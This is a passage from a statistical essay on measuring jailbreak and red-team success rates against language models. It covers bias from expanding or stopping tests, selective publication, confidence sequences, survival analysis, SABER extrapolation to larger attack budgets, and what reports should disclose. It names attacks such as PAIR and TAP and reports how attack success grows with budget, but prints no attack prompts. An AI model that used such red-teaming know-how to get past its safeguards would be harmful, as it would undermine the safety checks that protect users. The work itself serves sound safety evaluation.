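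The same reasoning works for a red team. Suppose the true rate is 2% and the team looks once, after 20 attempts, then makes anywhere from 0 to 80 more. The first batch should contain 0.4 successes on average. It contains none 67% of the time, so the average shortfall across all first batches is 0.27 successes, or 1.34 percentage points of the batch's rate. The average excess is the same. The first batch makes up all of the final rate if the team stops and a fifth of it if the team adds 80 attempts, so the marginal bias can be at most four-fifths of 1.34, or 1.07 points, in either direction. A team that adds 80 attempts after any success and otherwise stops will underestimate the rate by this maximum on average, reporting a mean of 0.93% over all runs.

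Graf and colleagues found that requiring a second stage at least as large as the first roughly halved the worst case in trials with no maximum size. If the red team always made at least 20 more attempts, but still no more than 80, its limit would fall from 1.07 points to 0.40.

However, these limits apply only to the marginal bias, and the conditional bias can be far larger. If a team expanded only after 10 successes in 20, every expanded run would report at least 10%, whatever the true rate. The limits also assume a single look at a known point. If a team stops at its first success, its average error is well above the limits, at 6 points when the true rate is 2%.

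Brannath also describes an estimate that works even when the rule is unknown. It is an average of the two stages, weighted by their planned sample sizes. If the trial never stops at the first look, this estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, however the investigators chose the size of the second stage. In an example about limiting heart damage, the first stage had 179 patients and showed a difference of 4.0, while the second had 643 and showed 4.8. Pooling the patients gives about 4.6, and the weighted estimate is 4.5. A red-team could use this method only if it had set the weights beforehand and never stopped after the first batch. The method also relies on the normal approximation, which is poor for such small batches.

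### When the reason for expanding is missing from the log

A Bayesian can ignore an expansion rule that used only recorded results, even if nobody wrote the rule down. Gandenberger (2017) shows in *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions* that this holds even when the decision to expand depends partly on chance. A team's whim to continue testing therefore doesn't affect a Bayesian analysis, provided the whim has nothing to do with how weak the system is.

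The argument fails if the decision to expand testing used evidence nobody logged. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) calls a stopping rule informative if it carries information about the unknown quantity beyond what is in the data.

Suppose the true rate is either 1% or 5%, and a reader considers the two equally likely beforehand. Two successes in 100 attempts are 2.3 times as probable at 1% as at 5%, so the reader now gives the 5% rate a probability of 31%. But suppose the tester went beyond 20 attempts only because a colleague had tried the same attack 20 times, without recording the attempts, and succeeded at least once. The colleague had an 18% chance of at least one success if the true rate is 1%, and a 64% chance if it is 5%. A reader who knew this would give the 5% rate a probability of 61%.

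The naive rate has no conditional bias in this case. The colleague's results don't affect the tester's own attempts, so among runs that expanded for this reason, the 100 logged attempts succeed at the true rate on average. The missing information would still have improved the estimate.

A tester's hunch can work in the same way. Perhaps the tester continues because several of the first 20 answers came close to what the attack was meant to elicit, but they were logged as plain failures. If weak systems produce more near misses, the decision to continue is evidence of a higher success rate. Recording the near misses would mostly solve this problem, because the decision would then depend on logged data.

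If the rule for expanding testing is unknown, a Bayesian can assign probabilities to several possible rules. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) describes such an analysis, which assumes that the choice of rule is independent of the hypothesis before any data are seen. Red-teaming could easily violate this assumption. If a team gives larger budgets to systems it already suspects are weak, a rule that allows more testing is a sign that the system is weak.

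Gandenberger adds that a stopping rule can be informative to a reader even if it isn't to the researcher. In his example, a regulator receives results from a company that used a rule favourable to its own drug. The regulator suspects that the company would have risked using such a rule only after a disappointing pilot study that it didn't report. The choice of rule then counts against the drug, even though the reported data are accurate.

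He also gives a reason to care about stopping rules even when they carry no hidden information. If regulators ignore these rules, companies can learn to test until the results look good. In his simplified model, a regulator announces how strong the evidence must be from a fixed-size trial and from one that runs until it reaches a target, and the company then chooses between them. The regulator is never worse off for requiring stronger evidence from the second kind. Sometimes it must do so, because otherwise the harm from extra approvals of useless drugs would outweigh the benefit from extra approvals of good ones. A regulator who set a maximum red-team success rate for AI systems would face the same problem if developers could keep testing until the measured rate dipped below it.

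### Who publishes?

The decision to publish can also depend on the results, and the rule for it may be unwritten too. Robertson and colleagues leave publication bias out of their review as a separate subject. Shin and colleagues use a single framework that covers both when to stop collecting data and which results to single out afterwards.

Suppose teams publish only if at least one attempt succeeds. If each team makes a fixed 100 attempts and the true rate is 1%, the published rates average 1.6%, although no team expanded its testing. If the teams follow the 20-then-80 rule instead, the unpublished runs are exactly those that stopped after 20 failures. The published rates then average 1.9%, as before, and the conditional correction still works because it already excludes the stopped runs.

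Suppose a stricter filter, under which an expanded run is published only if the attack worked at least twice. The published rates then average 2.5%, and correcting for the expansion alone lowers that average only to 1.7%. Conditioning on both expansion and publication would give a maximum likelihood estimate of 0% for 2 successes in 100 attempts, because 2 is the smallest total that would be published.

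A developer may have the opposite preference. Suppose it uses the 20-then-80 rule and publishes an expanded run only if it had at most 2 successes. The published rates then average 1.5% when the true rate is 1%, which is too high, and 1.6% when the true rate is 2%, which is too low. The average barely changes even though the system is twice as easy to break. Shin and colleagues' theorem can't give the direction of this bias, because an extra success can either cause the expansion or prevent publication.

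You couldn't detect any of these filters from a complete log of one published run, but you might from a large collection of similar tests. If each test made 100 attempts and the true success rate was 1%, about 37% of fixed-size tests would find no successes, so a large collection in which every test found at least one would be suspicious.

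## How can a red-team report a rate that needs no such correction?

Most of these difficulties arise because a red team uses the same attempts to find an attack and to measure how often it works. A team that plans ahead can collect data that readers can interpret without knowing why testing continued.

### Find the attack first, then measure it

The simplest plan is to separate discovery from confirmation. During discovery, the team can try anything and expand its testing whenever it likes. It then chooses one attack and fixes in writing the exact prompts, the system version, the judge and the number of fresh attempts, say 300. It makes all 300 regardless of early results and publishes only their success rate. If 6 succeed, the rate is 2%, with an exact 95% interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%.

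No expansion rule can bias this rate, because the team fixed the number of attempts before seeing any of the results it counts. Any lucky successes that drew the team's attention to the attack are in the discovery data, which the rate leaves out. Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2020), in *Universal Inference*, use the same idea to build confidence sets for statistical models that standard methods can't handle. They split the data in two, calculate an estimate from one part by any method, and use the other part to compare it with other possible values. Given the first part, the estimate is a fixed number, so their guarantee holds whatever the method.

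The team must choose an attack before the fresh sample begins. Suppose it tries ten variants of an attack 20 times each, and every variant has a true success rate of 5%. The variant with the most successes will have a measured rate of 13% on average, because it is the luckiest of ten. If the team then makes 200 fresh attempts with that variant, the measured rate will average 5%. But if it makes 200 fresh attempts with each of the ten and publishes the highest rate, that rate will average about 7.5%, because the team has again picked the luckiest variant.

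Repeated testing of a fixed prompt has a precedent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) samples many responses to identical or nearly identical prompts to estimate how often a model fails, and finds that repeated sampling changes which models look more reliable.

The discovery attempts then no longer count towards the rate, and measuring a robust system's rate takes a large fresh sample. Even 300 failed attempts in a row only rule out rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. The team also has to publish the result whatever it is, because repeating a disappointing confirmation until the result looks better would bring back the selection bias.

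Freezing the attack is harder when the attacker adapts to the system's answers. The team can freeze an automated attacker's program and budget, and count a whole run against one target behaviour as a single observation. It also has to erase what the attacker learned in earlier runs, or the results will depend on the order of the behaviours. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) tests programs that choose the next attack from earlier results. It lets them learn from one request to the next, but resets them for each combination of model and safeguard, and repeats the test with the requests in five different orders. A team can't reset a human tester, but a new tester could carry out a frozen attack from written instructions.

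The confirmed rate describes one attack on the behaviours in the fresh sample. If the team developed the attack on five behaviours and wants to report a rate for a hundred, it needs fresh behaviours as well as fresh attempts. The rate also can't measure the system's overall risk, because somebody may find a better attack. Anthropic's first computer-use attacker had a 0% success rate against Claude Opus 4.5, and confirming that rate would not have shown that a stronger attacker could reach 28.0%.

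### An interval that allows stopping at any time

Fixing the number of attempts in advance wastes effort if the answer becomes clear early, and a team may not keep to that number. The team can instead use a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one after each attempt. With 95% probability, every interval in the series contains the true rate. The team can therefore stop whenever it likes and report the latest interval.

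Hsu and Shekhar (2026) explain in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* that an ordinary confidence interval has its stated coverage only at a sample size chosen beforehand.

A simple confidence sequence for success counts takes only a few steps to derive. Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability $p$, and the team has seen $s$ successes in $n$ attempts. To decide whether a particular $p$ is believable, compare the probability it gives to these results with the average probability given by all rates $u$ between 0 and 1:

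$$W_n(p)=\frac{\int_0^1 u^s(1-u)^{n-s}\,du}{p^s(1-p)^{n-s}}$$

A large $W_n(p)$ means that other rates explain the results much better than $p$ does.

If $p$ is the true rate, $W$ starts at 1 and stays there on average. For any single $u$, a success multiplies the ratio by $u/p$ and a failure multiplies it by $(1-u)/(1-p)$. These happen with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, so the average multiplier is $u+(1-u)=1$. Averaging over all values of $u$ doesn't change this.

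So $W$ behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 unit and can't go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 (Ville's inequality). If the team keeps every $p$ for which $W_n(p)$ is below 20, it therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever excluding the true rate.

The integral equals $1/[(n+1)\binom{n}{s}]$, so the team keeps every $p$ that satisfies

$$\binom{n}{s}p^s(1-p)^{n-s}>\frac{0.05}{n+1}$$

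The left side is the ordinary binomial probability of getting $s$ successes in $n$ attempts. For 2 in 100, the cutoff on the right is about 0.0005, and the rates that pass it range from 0.03% to 11.3%. Wasserman and colleagues describe the same kind of set with any prior in place of the uniform average.

| Result | Exact interval, sample size fixed in advance | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
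| 0 in 100 | 0% to 3.6% | 0% to 7.3% |
| 2 in 100 | 0.2% to 7.0% | 0.03% to 11.3% |
| 10 in 100 | 4.9% to 17.6% | 2.9% to 22.8% |
| 20 in 1,000 | 1.2% to 3.1% | 0.7% to 4.2% |

For 2 successes in 100 attempts, allowing the team to stop at any time makes the interval about two-thirds wider. The extra width seems reasonable for a team that can't say what its expansion rule was, since the calculation doesn't use one.

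But the 95% applies to all runs, including those that stopped early and went unpublished. Under the 20-then-80 rule with a true rate of one in a million, nearly every expanded run ends with 1 success in 100. The lower limit for that result is about five in a million, so the interval misses the true rate in nearly all expanded runs. The overall guarantee still holds because hardly any runs expand. In general, the share of expanded runs whose interval misses the true rate can be as high as 5% divided by the chance of expanding. A sequence that starts from zero after the decision to expand would be better for a reader who sees only expanded runs.

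The sequence also supplies no corrected point estimate. The naive 2% in the middle of the interval is as biased as before.

### If the success rate changes

The uniform mixture assumes a single $p$. A cruder confidence sequence covers the average of the attempts' success chances, even if each chance depends on earlier results. It relies on a fact known as Hoeffding's lemma. If an attempt's outcome $x$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, then for any number $\lambda$ the quantity

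$$e^{\lambda(x-p)-\lambda^2/8}$$

has an average of at most 1, whatever $p$ is. Multiplying these factors together gives another game in which the gambler has no advantage, and $p$ can be different in every round. Averaging over $\lambda$ with a bell curve centred on zero, with variance 1/3, leads to an interval of about ±15 percentage points after 100 attempts. For 2 in 100, it runs from 0 to about 17%.

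This interval covers the average chance of success over the attempts the team actually made. If the attacker learns, that average depends on the budget, so few readers want it, even though the interval is valid.

Hsu and Shekhar estimate a more useful average, a new model's mean score on a fixed set of questions, without asking every question. Each question has its own chance of a correct answer, which their method predicts from the records of earlier models and uses to pick the next question. It picks at random, with known probabilities that are all above zero, and adjusts the estimate for those probabilities. The confidence sequence therefore stays valid even if the predictions are bad, though it narrows more slowly. In their experiments, picking questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better than the more elaborate rules. A red team could use this method with target behaviours in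 place of questions, provided its attacker didn't improve during testing.

The published use of confidence sequences closest to testing a frozen attack concerns factual errors. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) samples independent answers to one fixed question until a confidence sequence shows that the model's rate of invalid answers is below or above a chosen limit. If the sampling budget runs out first, the question counts as undecided. A red team could do the same with a frozen attack and a maximum acceptable success rate. The result would often be undecided, since the table shows that even 100 straight failures do not rule out success rates up to 7.3%.

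### Measuring effort instead

A team can also report how many attempts the first success took. Stopping at that success is then part of the measurement, as it is in UK AISI's search times. But if the team gives up after 100 failed attempts to elicit a behaviour, it knows only that the first success would have taken more than 100. Statisticians call such an observation censored, and medical researchers face the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive.

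Several recent measures count a behaviour that didn't break as if it had taken the maximum number of attempts to break. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* uses a maximum of 5, and *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses 100. This hides most of the difference between robust systems. With a limit of 100, a system that breaks on 2% of attempts averages 43 attempts, and one that breaks on 0.1% averages 95. Without the limit, the averages would be 50 and 1,000. In one *Fair ASR* test, an attack broke none of the requests, so its average was exactly the limit of 100 calls.

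*TRACE* (2026) instead divides the average effort by the share of behaviours broken, which equals total effort divided by total successes. This removes the problem if every attempt has the same chance of success. In the second example, about 9.5% of behaviours break, and 95 divided by 0.095 is 1,000. The method doesn't work when some behaviours are easier to break than others. If one behaviour in five breaks on 10% of attempts and the rest never break, the method gives about 410 attempts per success with a limit of 100 and 810 with a limit of 200.

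Survival analysis, the branch of statistics for censored times, estimates the share of behaviours still unbroken after each number of attempts. Suppose a team makes up to 20 attempts at each of 100 behaviours and breaks 20 of them. Its budget covers up to 80 more attempts at only 40 of the 80 survivors, so it picks 40 at random and breaks 10. It has now broken 30 of the 100 behaviours, but 30% underestimates the within-100 rate because half the survivors never got their remaining attempts. The survival estimate multiplies the 80% unbroken after 20 attempts by the 75% of retested survivors still unbroken after up to 80 more. This gives 60% unbroken, so the estimated within-100 rate is 40%.

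That calculation is valid only if the 40 behaviours are typical of the 80. If the team had continued with those for which the system's answers looked most promising, 40% would probably be too high. *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, 2026) is a preliminary application of these methods to repeated jailbreak attempts.

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to set a lower bound, for each new prompt, on the number of responses before the first unsafe one. A program predicts this number, and the method then adjusts the predictions using a separate set of prompts, so that the bounds hold for a chosen share of new prompts, such as 90%. Each prompt in that set has its own limit on the number of responses. Only prompts with a high enough limit can be used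 to check whether a bound holds, so they get extra weight to represent the others. In tests with Llama 3.2 on prompts that can lead to toxic text, the bounds were more informative and more reliable than those from simpler methods.

The guarantee allows any dependence between successive responses to the same prompt, so it covers an attacker that learns during its attack on one behaviour. But the prompts must be independent of each other, which rules out an attacker that uses what it learned from one behaviour to attack the next. The limits also can't depend on the responses. Davidov and colleagues can set a higher limit for a prompt that looks risky beforehand, but they can't raise it after seeing a nearly unsafe early answer, as red teams often want to do.

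### Shared budgets and penalties for effort

He and colleagues account for effort by giving every attack the same maximum number of calls to the target and publishing the within-k rate at each number of calls up to that maximum. The ranking of the 11 attacks they tested depended on the number of calls allowed. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of behaviours within 5 calls, compared with 43.5% for a simpler attack that tries random variations. Within 100 calls, the simpler attack was ahead, by 96.0% to 91.5%.

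Such a curve needs no correction for stopping at the first success, because later attempts couldn't change any point on it. It doesn't include work done away from the target, so He and colleagues separately count calls to the attacker's own model. The attack that needed the fewest calls to the target made many calls to the attacker's model.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* combines success and effort in one score. Each broken behaviour counts as

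$$1-0.2\left(\frac{K}{N}\right)^2$$

where $K$ is the number of calls after the first and $N$ is the maximum. An unbroken behaviour counts as zero. The score is the average over all behaviours, and its developers, Menon and Cheng, recommend publishing it next to the ordinary rate.

The penalty is mild and rather arbitrary. A success halfway through the budget counts as 0.95 and one at the end as 0.8, whether the budget was 20 calls or 250. In the published results for PAIR, one of the three attacks tested, the score is exactly 0.8 times the ordinary rate for all three models (48% instead of 60%, for example). Every PAIR success therefore got the maximum penalty, and the score doesn't show which came early. The curve from He and colleagues seems more useful, because readers can look up the budget they care about.

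Early successes are common enough for this to matter. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that first successes were concentrated in the earliest steps of an attack, as one would expect if some behaviours are much easier to elicit than others.

### Predicting the rate at a larger budget

Differences between behaviours can also become part of the model. SABER, the method in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predicts a within-k rate for a large budget from a much smaller test. It makes $n$ attempts at each behaviour and fits the beta distribution of success chances that best explains the counts. One parameter of that distribution, $\alpha$, determines how fast the share of unbroken behaviours falls. The prediction for a larger number of attempts $N$ is

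$$\text{within-}N\text{ rate}\approx 1-(1-\text{within-}n\text{ rate})\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose 63% of behaviours break within 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4. Increasing the attempts to 1,000 multiplies the unbroken 37% by $0.1^{0.4}$, or about 0.40. That leaves about 15% unbroken, so the predicted success rate is about 85%.

A behaviour with no successes in 100 attempts might still have a 0.5% chance of success per attempt, in which case it would almost certainly break within 1,000. The obvious alternative, calculating each behaviour's chance of breaking within 1,000 attempts from its measured success rate, would treat that behaviour as unbreakable.

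The developers tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, using twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. It used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the simple calculation. Here are four of the twelve combinations.

| Attack and model | Judge | Actual within-1,000 rate | Simple calculation | SABER |
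|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1 mini | HarmBench classifier | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Random text changes on GPT-4.1 mini | HarmBench classifier | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Random text changes on GPT-4.1 mini | Language model | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
| Jailbreak-R1 on Llama 3.1 8B | Language model | 92.7% | 73.3% | 90.6% |

SABER's largest error, 6 points, is in the third row. The method can also estimate how many attempts it would take to break 95% of requests. In three published cases, those estimates were 4% too low, 12% too low and 19% too high.

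SABER's calculation uses only the numbers of attempts and successes for each behaviour, and the number of attempts can differ between behaviours. A rule that expands testing based only on recorded results therefore needs no term in the calculation, for the same reason that a Bayesian can ignore the stopping rule. A team could test weak behaviours longer, or stop testing each one at its first success, and still fit the model. SABER's developers don't discuss this advantage. They tested unequal budgets only with random numbers of attempts, and the errors were somewhat larger than with equal budgets. Budgets that depend on the results remain untested.

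All of this depends on the model being right. Every attempt at the same behaviour must have the same chance of success, which excludes an attacker that learns. The shape of the distribution also matters, especially near zero, where a small test gives little information. For example, when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 on attacks that people had already written, the measured success rates were 4.7% for 1 attempt, 33.6% for 10 and 63.0% for 100. A beta distribution that matches the rates for 1 and 100 attempts gives about 27% for 10, and predicts that 84% of cases would break within 1,000. The two-group model from earlier, in which 37% of cases never break, fits the three measured rates better and predicts 63% within 1,000 attempts.

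SABER's test also gives little evidence about robust systems, because at least 72% of requests broke within 1,000 attempts in all twelve combinations. If almost no requests break in the small test, there are too few successes to estimate $\alpha$. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, also found that prompt injection can turn slow polynomial growth in the success rate into exponential growth, so a curve fitted to one attack may predict another's success rate poorly.

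### Leaving part of the decision to chance

A team that wants to pursue promising behaviours can still get an unbiased average if it makes some of its choices at random and records the probabilities. It then weights each behaviour it continued with by one over the probability of continuing. A behaviour that had a one in four chance of being continued counts four times, once for itself and three times for similar behaviours that the team dropped.

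Suppose a team tests 100 behaviours briefly and 20 of them break. It continues with all 20, and with each of the other 80 with probability one in four, which happens to give another 20. In the second round, attempts succeed 30% of the time on the first group and 2% on the second. The unweighted average over the 40 behaviours is 16%. The weighted average is

$$\frac{20\times 30\%+4\times 20\times 2\%}{100}=7.6\%$$

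This estimates the average second-round rate if the team had continued with all 100. It needs no model of how behaviours differ, but every behaviour must have some chance of continuing. If the team always drops behaviours that didn't break, weighting can't correct for their absence. Very small probabilities are also a problem, because a single behaviour that continued with a 1% chance would count a hundred times.

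*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) uses such weights to predict how many steps an AI agent will need to complete a task. Two of the three had already studied the equivalent problem for attacks in *How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (2026), on how to divide a testing budget between conversations as results come in. The newer method takes tasks one at a time and randomly either runs each one up to its predicted limit or skips it. The probability of running a task can depend on the results of earlier tasks, which Davidov and colleagues' method doesn't allow, but it never falls below a set minimum. On software tasks, the resulting limits held about 90% of the time, as intended, while the unadjusted predictions held much less often. The guarantee applies to the average over the whole stream of tasks, so the limits could hold less often for a particular kind of task.

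Human testers rarely have such probabilities to log, because they pursue an answer when it looks promising, not by random draw. Automated attackers are better suited to logging probabilities. One program in *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* uses Thompson sampling, which picks each option at random with a probability equal to its current chance of being the best. The developer of such a program could calculate and record those probabilities, and set a minimum so that none gets too close to zero.

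A human team can adapt this idea. If the first batch of 20 attempts is unsuccessful, the team uses a random number generator to give itself a 10% chance of making the other 80. It then knows its chance of continuing after failure and can use the earlier correction for that chance. If every attempt is equally likely to succeed, the corrected rate for 2 successes in 100 attempts is 1.32%.

### What to disclose

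Even a team that used none of these methods can publish enough for readers to judge its rate. Zhang and colleagues argue that evaluations should report their budgets explicitly, and Chouldechova and colleagues' account of what a success rate estimates makes the threat model essential. A report should include:

- the version of the system and its safeguards, and the time of any change during testing
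- what counted as a success, how the judge decided, and how often the judge was wrong on a checked sample
- where the target behaviours came from, and what the attacker knew and had practised on
- whether the rate is per attempt or within k, with both the numerator and the denominator
- the maximum number of attempts at each behaviour, and how many behaviours were still unbroken when testing stopped
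- the expansion rule, or a plain statement that there was none
- the results in order, with a mark wherever the attack changed and discovery kept apart from confirmation
- any random choices and their probabilities
- how many other tests of the same system the team ran and did not publish
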